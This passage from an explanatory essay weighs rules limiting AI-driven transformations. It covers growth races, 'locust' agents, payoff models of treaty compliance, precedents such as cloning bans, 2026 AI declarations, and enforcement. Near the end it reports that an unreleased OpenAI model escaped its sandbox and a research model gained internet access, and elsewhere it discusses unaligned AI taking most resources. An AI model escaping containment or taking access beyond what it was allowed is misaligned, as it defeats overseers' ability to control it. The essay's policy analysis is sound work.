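| 3.8 points | 121 | 58 |
| 25 points | 18 | 9 |

A one-time loss matters much less than slower growth year after year. If the restriction immediately destroyed a tenth of the restricted side's resources, its share would fall from 99% to 98.9%.

Competition with unrestricted rivals is another reason to prefer the human-lives version. Feeding and sheltering people is a roughly fixed expense, so its share of the economy shrinks as the economy grows. Under the strict means version, the gap with unrestricted rivals would probably widen, because AI would keep getting faster at inventing methods while people wouldn't get much faster at learning them.

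The length of the race also matters. With a 25-point gap in growth rates, the restricted side would still have 89% of the resources after ten years, but only 40% after twenty. Christiano expects people to take years or decades to decide, so at that rate the rival might overtake them before they finish.

The formula leaves out the majority's best option, which is to stop the dangerous minority. Christiano notes that people with most of the world's resources can do this, so they don't have to grow faster than the minority. Whether they could also get rivals to agree to limits is a separate question.

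The starting point may be the weakest part of the example. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees that people who controlled 99% of resources, had solved alignment and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their share, but he finds it less clear how they would reach that position. If people fail to solve alignment and deploy AI anyway, he expects unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. A group that adopted the restriction while most developers ignored it would start in the minority, and Taylor's theorem would not guarantee that it kept its share.

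### How much delay a leading developer can afford

If the leading developer accepted the restriction, it could lose some time before others caught up. Its current lead over them gives a rough idea of how much.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. By this measure, the best downloadable models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

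The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, on tests of hacking skills, two recent downloadable models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

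A leader might be able to accept a delay of four to ten months from the restriction. That could be enough for a single delay, such as adding a check on what an AI does to people, but not for a delay that recurred with every new model. Suppose the rival needs six months for each generation of AI and the restricted developer needs seven, because its engineers spend a month understanding the new methods. A four-month lead would be gone after four generations, a little over two years.

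A leader with close competitors has even less time. The top American companies sometimes overtake one another within weeks, so a leader that accepted a three-month delay while its rivals did not would probably lose first place. In Kokotajlo's fastest scenario, where a delay of 100 days decides the outcome, it would lose the race.

### Values that burn everything for speed

Carlsmith worries that some rivals could win because of what they value, even if everyone has solved alignment. He distinguishes this from contests that hurt all sides, such as arms races, where the countries would all rather spend less on weapons and so have a reason to make a deal.

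A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser would behave identically while gathering resources and differ only in how they used them afterwards. Neither wants to waste a galaxy, so they could agree not to.

Carlsmith uses the word "locusts" for agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further purpose for them. A locust might reach a new galaxy and burn it up to travel 1% faster to the next one. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would refuse to do this and might fall behind. An agreement to slow down wouldn't help, because the locust wants to burn resources for its own sake.

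In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admits it is a little unfair to choose the rival's values to cause the most trouble. Perhaps nobody will ever build a pure locust. But he thinks competition pushes agents in this direction by rewarding those that value power for its own sake.

Some of his other examples apply to restricted AI. An agent that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that is willing to, and an agent that has to protect frail biological people has a weakness that others lack. Agents that reflect less may also have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. The restriction imposes all of these handicaps to some degree, because a restricted AI has to obey firm limits, protect people as they are and give them time to think.

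Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would need strong limits on competition, at least to keep locusts from becoming powerful. He finds such limits frightening too, because whoever enforced them might become a tyrant or halt progress. He also doubts that a world run by locusts would be completely worthless, because they would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious.

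Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks Carlsmith overestimates the danger. He puts the chance that defence will be easier than attack in space at about 80%, and in that case locusts couldn't take much from anyone else. On these odds, ignoring them would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

The LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's talk explains this estimate. Resources in space are far apart and take a lot of energy to reach quickly. Whoever arrives first could use a small fraction of them for defence, and an attacker would have to send far more to win. But the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack, and an attacker might be able to make stars explode or collapse matter into black holes.

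Greenblatt also worries about vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread and destroy everything it reached. He thinks there may be a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could cause it. If so, even a rival with very few resources could trigger it, and good defences around each star would not help.

### Racing to the stars

Greenblatt's other concern is a race to launch space probes, which would put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. Strong defences would make this worse, because if whoever reaches a star first can defend it with few resources, arriving second is almost as bad as not arriving.

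Christiano's guess that a year's delay loses only a billionth of the future's value holds only if no rival is also expanding into space. If two sides launch probes from Earth at the same speed, the side that launches a week earlier reaches every star a week earlier. The later side could lose every star the other side aims for.

But over long distances, speed matters more than an early start. If a rival launched probes ten years early at 98% of the speed of light, the restricted side's probes, travelling at 99%, would overtake them after about 970 light-years. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Locusts would also gain about a thousand years over that distance if they could raise their speed from 98% to 99% by burning everything they found.

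Using a permanently worse probe would therefore lose far more stars than waiting ten years for a better one. This is a serious problem for the strict means version, because the fastest probe may be one that no engineer can understand. The human-lives version allows any design that leaves people alone.

The results version allows probes that clearly have no minds. They could claim stars and guard them while people on Earth decided who should live there, which would keep nearly all the flexible influence that early settlement would bring. But a probe that met a rival a thousand light-years from Earth would wait two thousand years for advice, so people would have to decide before launch what it could do on its own.

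## Whether rivals can be held to the same limits

People don't have to keep pace with a rival they can stop, and a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad. Christiano points this out at the end of his essay on strategy stealing, the hope that people with aligned AI can copy whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. In the comments, Dai suggests that if copying proves too hard, people should focus on coordinating governments or on getting far enough ahead to prevent unaligned AI from arising.

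A majority can only do this if it holds together. Christiano thinks people have reasonable ways to keep a coalition together, such as sharing what it produces or voting to overrule certain uses of that output, though these work best among people who already trust one another. He is less sure what a majority can do about threats. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything, the other 99% can't make a matching threat. A coalition that wants to stop a rival therefore has to act before the rival can make such a threat.

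ARC's report on ELK mentions a gentler option, in which AIs agree among themselves to change the world slowly. This option depends on the parties wanting an agreement.

### Rivals who would rather slow down

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to hold their AI to the restriction. Both would like a world that people can still check, but each could gain by being the only one to ignore the restriction. The scores are illustrative.

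| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A does not restrict | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A scores higher by not restricting, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, each ends up with 1 when they could have had 3.

If the two countries face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten to drop the restriction as soon as the other does. A country that cheats then gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it benefits only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. Slower detection makes restraint harder to sustain, because if two rounds pass before anyone notices, cheating benefits any country that values each round less than about 71% as much as the one before.

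The countries could also agree on a penalty. Let g be what a cheat gains over mutual restraint, p the chance that the others catch it in time to cancel the gain, and F the penalty. On average, cheating brings (1 − p)g − pF, so restraint holds if

p > g / (g + F)

In the table, g is 2. A penalty of 2 is enough if the others catch more than half of all breaches, and a penalty of 6 is enough if they catch more than a quarter.

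The gain from cheating, g, depends on the version of the restriction. Uploading people wouldn't help a country much in a war or a market, so under the human-lives version g might be only 0.2. A penalty of 2 would then deter cheating if other countries caught one breach in ten. A country that ignored a strict means version could use every chip design and battle plan its AI came up with. If that made g 20, the same penalty would deter cheating only if other countries caught more than 91% of breaches.

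The formula fails if cheating gives one party a decisive and permanent lead, because nobody could then impose the penalty. The others would have to catch the cheat while they could still act.

### Rivals who want the race

Some rivals would get nothing from a treaty. The extreme case is Carlsmith's "locusts", which want to burn resources as fast as possible. If B scores 0 whenever it restricts its AI and 5 whenever it doesn't, mutual restraint gives B its worst score. If a caught breach scores -2 instead of 5, B is deterred only if the others catch more than 71% of breaches.

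Violations by locusts would also be harder to catch. A country that wants the agreement to last has a reason to admit inspectors, since they reassure the other side. A locust would admit them only under pressure, and would go back to expanding as soon as the pressure stopped. Taking away its chips or electricity would be more reliable than threatening it.

AI companies disagree about slowing down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Altman's idea fits the payoff table, since a company that would gladly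 pause with its rivals may still refuse to pause alone. Companies that sell chips or hope to catch up have less to gain from a pause, but they want profits and customers, so governments could still offer them something in return for accepting limits.

### Three technologies that people have held back

Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for almost thirty years. In 1997, Scottish researchers announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult sheep's cell. She was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the method on people would have been reckless. Dozens of countries banned it, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The bans deprived people of very little, mainly a way for some infertile couples to have a genetically related child.

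Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002. It never let independent scientists test her DNA, and no one has confirmed a cloned human birth since. A DNA test would confirm a real case, because a clone's DNA matches the donor's, but investigators would have to know which child to test.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so the people who lose most from a ban are the few who can't produce an unaffected embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it.

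In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, despite the limits on doing so, in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Outsiders found out because he had entered the trial in a public registry, where a journalist found it, and because he wanted the credit and had prepared videos for the announcement. Several scientists abroad had known about his plans and raised no public alarm.

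The restraint may not last. In 2025 an American company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread widely. Some of them had been working towards making such cells and stopped. They gave up a possible cheap way to make mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can still make mirror molecules without living cells, and the group wanted that work to continue.

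Nobody seems to have abandoned the restraint on mirror life, but it has hardly been tested, because the scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Unusual orders for mirror-image molecules might reveal a project. Otherwise the first sign could be an outbreak, and a penalty would no longer help by then.

These cases are only mildly encouraging, because in each of them g was small. No country feared that a neighbour would gain wealth or a military advantage by cloning babies. With biological weapons, g was larger. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning them, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how big it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. He Jiankui wanted people to know what he had done, but a developer who broke the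 restriction to get ahead would have a strong reason to hide it.

### Which exotic transformations could outsiders see?

The first human upload would probably be hard to hide. Imaging even a mouse brain would currently cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons. A project on that scale would have to buy so many electron microscopes that their makers would notice.

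Once someone has a working upload, further copies could be very hard to detect, because each is a file that looks like any other program from outside a data centre. Inspectors would need to see what the machines were running. Cloning is easier to police in this respect, since every clone needs a pregnancy and a birth.

Replacing most of a living person's brain would be about as hard to hide as gene editing. Patients have relatives and other doctors who might notice, an ordinary scan would reveal electronic parts, and a clinic would have to make itself known to attract customers. A government or a cult could still do it in secret to people it controlled.

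Everyone would notice rockets leaving Earth, because satellites already detect the heat of launches. But they couldn't tell whether a probe carried digital minds, and they couldn't call it back if they found out later. Factories in the asteroid belt could build probes with far fewer witnesses. A molecular factory on Earth might fit inside an ordinary building, so inspectors would have to look for unusual products or supplies.

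Breaches of the strict means version would be the hardest to detect, because they depend on what people understand. If a company said that its engineers understood a chip its AI had designed, inspectors would have to examine the engineers to check. Even an honest engineer can think she understands a design when she doesn't. Under the looser version, inspectors could at least ask for the trial results.

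Rivals would gain little strategically by cheating on the human-lives version, and many breaches would involve a patient whom somebody might miss or examine. The version's main weakness is that existing uploads could be copied in secret.

### What governments and companies agreed in late 2026

Several declarations from autumn 2026 deal with advanced AI, but none limits the kinds of change AI may bring about. They mostly cover testing, reporting and human control.

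On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution, if created, could in principle check compliance with a rule like the restriction, but the thresholds concern what a model can do, not what people use it for. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders weren't among the original signatories.

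Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination that week but wanted practical solutions to follow.

The Paris Call of November 9 is more detailed. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and better sharing of information about serious incidents. If companies and governments keep these promises, p should rise, since insiders are often the first to know about a breach. The declaration mainly addresses loss of control and misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company could upload a volunteer without violating it, provided the company disclosed the known risks and could switch the AI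 off.

The Dutch text lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*) counted six countries and ten companies, and noted that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. Because the two leading AI powers stayed out, the signatories would have trouble punishing their most important rivals.

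Britain hopes to do better when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact". These are that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

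The first of these principles comes closer to the purpose of the restriction than any other commitment on offer, since people can't tell that something has gone wrong if they can no longer say whether a patient is alive. But the compact doesn't make this explicit, and it is still only a proposal. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), Enikos' Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says Britain will have to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions on a very tight timetable.

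UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for something broader. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that in Barbados on November 23 he urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that people must keep control over life-and-death decisions, and he repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A weapons treaty would at least forbid a particular kind of action, but it wouldn't be a version of the restriction, because people can understand what a drone strike does.

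Campaigners have asked for more general bans. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people support, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits to unacceptable risks such as engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation. A red line would suit the human-lives version, since "no AI may upload a person" is short and fairly clear, but the campaign is mainly concerned with more immediate dangers.

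### One company's pause

OpenAI has gone further on its own than any of these declarations require. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model might be dangerously good at hacking.

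In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research and closely monitoring the ones its own staff use.

A company can evidently pause briefly without its rivals' agreement, as OpenAI did for eleven days. That was a small part of a lead measured in months, and OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts less than a week after the pause ended. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since an escaped model could have seriously harmed the company. Restraint is harder in the situation the payoff table describes, where it mostly benefits other people and continues for years.

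During the pause, OpenAI was fixing its containment, not limiting the kinds of change AI may bring about, and it could resume the same work afterwards. Outsiders had to rely largely on the company's word that training had stopped.

### The dangers of a strong enforcer

A body strong enough to stop every rival could also block much else, including new medical treatments. People would blame its officials for allowing a disastrous treatment, but few would know which cures they had delayed, so the officials would have reason to be too cautious. About 62 million people die each year, so delaying rejuvenation medicine by even one year could do more harm than many of the breaches the body prevented.

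Enforcement would also become more intrusive as technology improved. Aguirre's figure for image recognition suggests that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that continues, a system that needs a large data centre today will need about a hundredth as much computation in five years and a ten-thousandth in ten. Inspectors might start with a few dozen sites and eventually have to monitor offices and homes.

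In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that if some future invention would let almost anyone destroy civilisation, preventing this might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones, so that officers could intervene within minutes. He recognised that such a system could help a tyrant. Most exotic transformations are far less dangerous than the inventions he had in mind, and it would be absurd to watch everyone all the time to stop people from secretly uploading their minds.

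The enforcer would need powerful AI to find hidden projects. If that AI has to obey the strict means version, it may fail to catch rivals that use methods nobody understands. If it is exempt, the enforcer has the only unrestricted AI in the world and can decide when everyone else's restrictions end. An enforcer of the human-lives version wouldn't need an exemption, because finding an illegal clinic doesn't require uploading anyone.

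Governments can limit these dangers by dividing the enforcer's power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but it can't punish anyone and has to refer serious breaches to the UN Security Council. This makes the agency hard to abuse but easy to defy. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed didn't make it disarm. A body able to stop North Korea would have needed the kind of power that people fear in an enforcer.

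The mandate could also expire unless countries renewed it. That would guard against endless postponement, but a rival that wanted to race could wait for the renewal to fail.

The power an enforcer needs depends on the rule. Most countries already license surgeons, inspect hospitals and investigate unexplained deaths, so enforcing a ban on uploading patients would require few new powers, at least until uploads existed and people could copy them. To enforce the results version of the ban, inspectors would have to look inside every data centre on Earth, and eventually every probe beyond it, and decide whether the machines there had minds.
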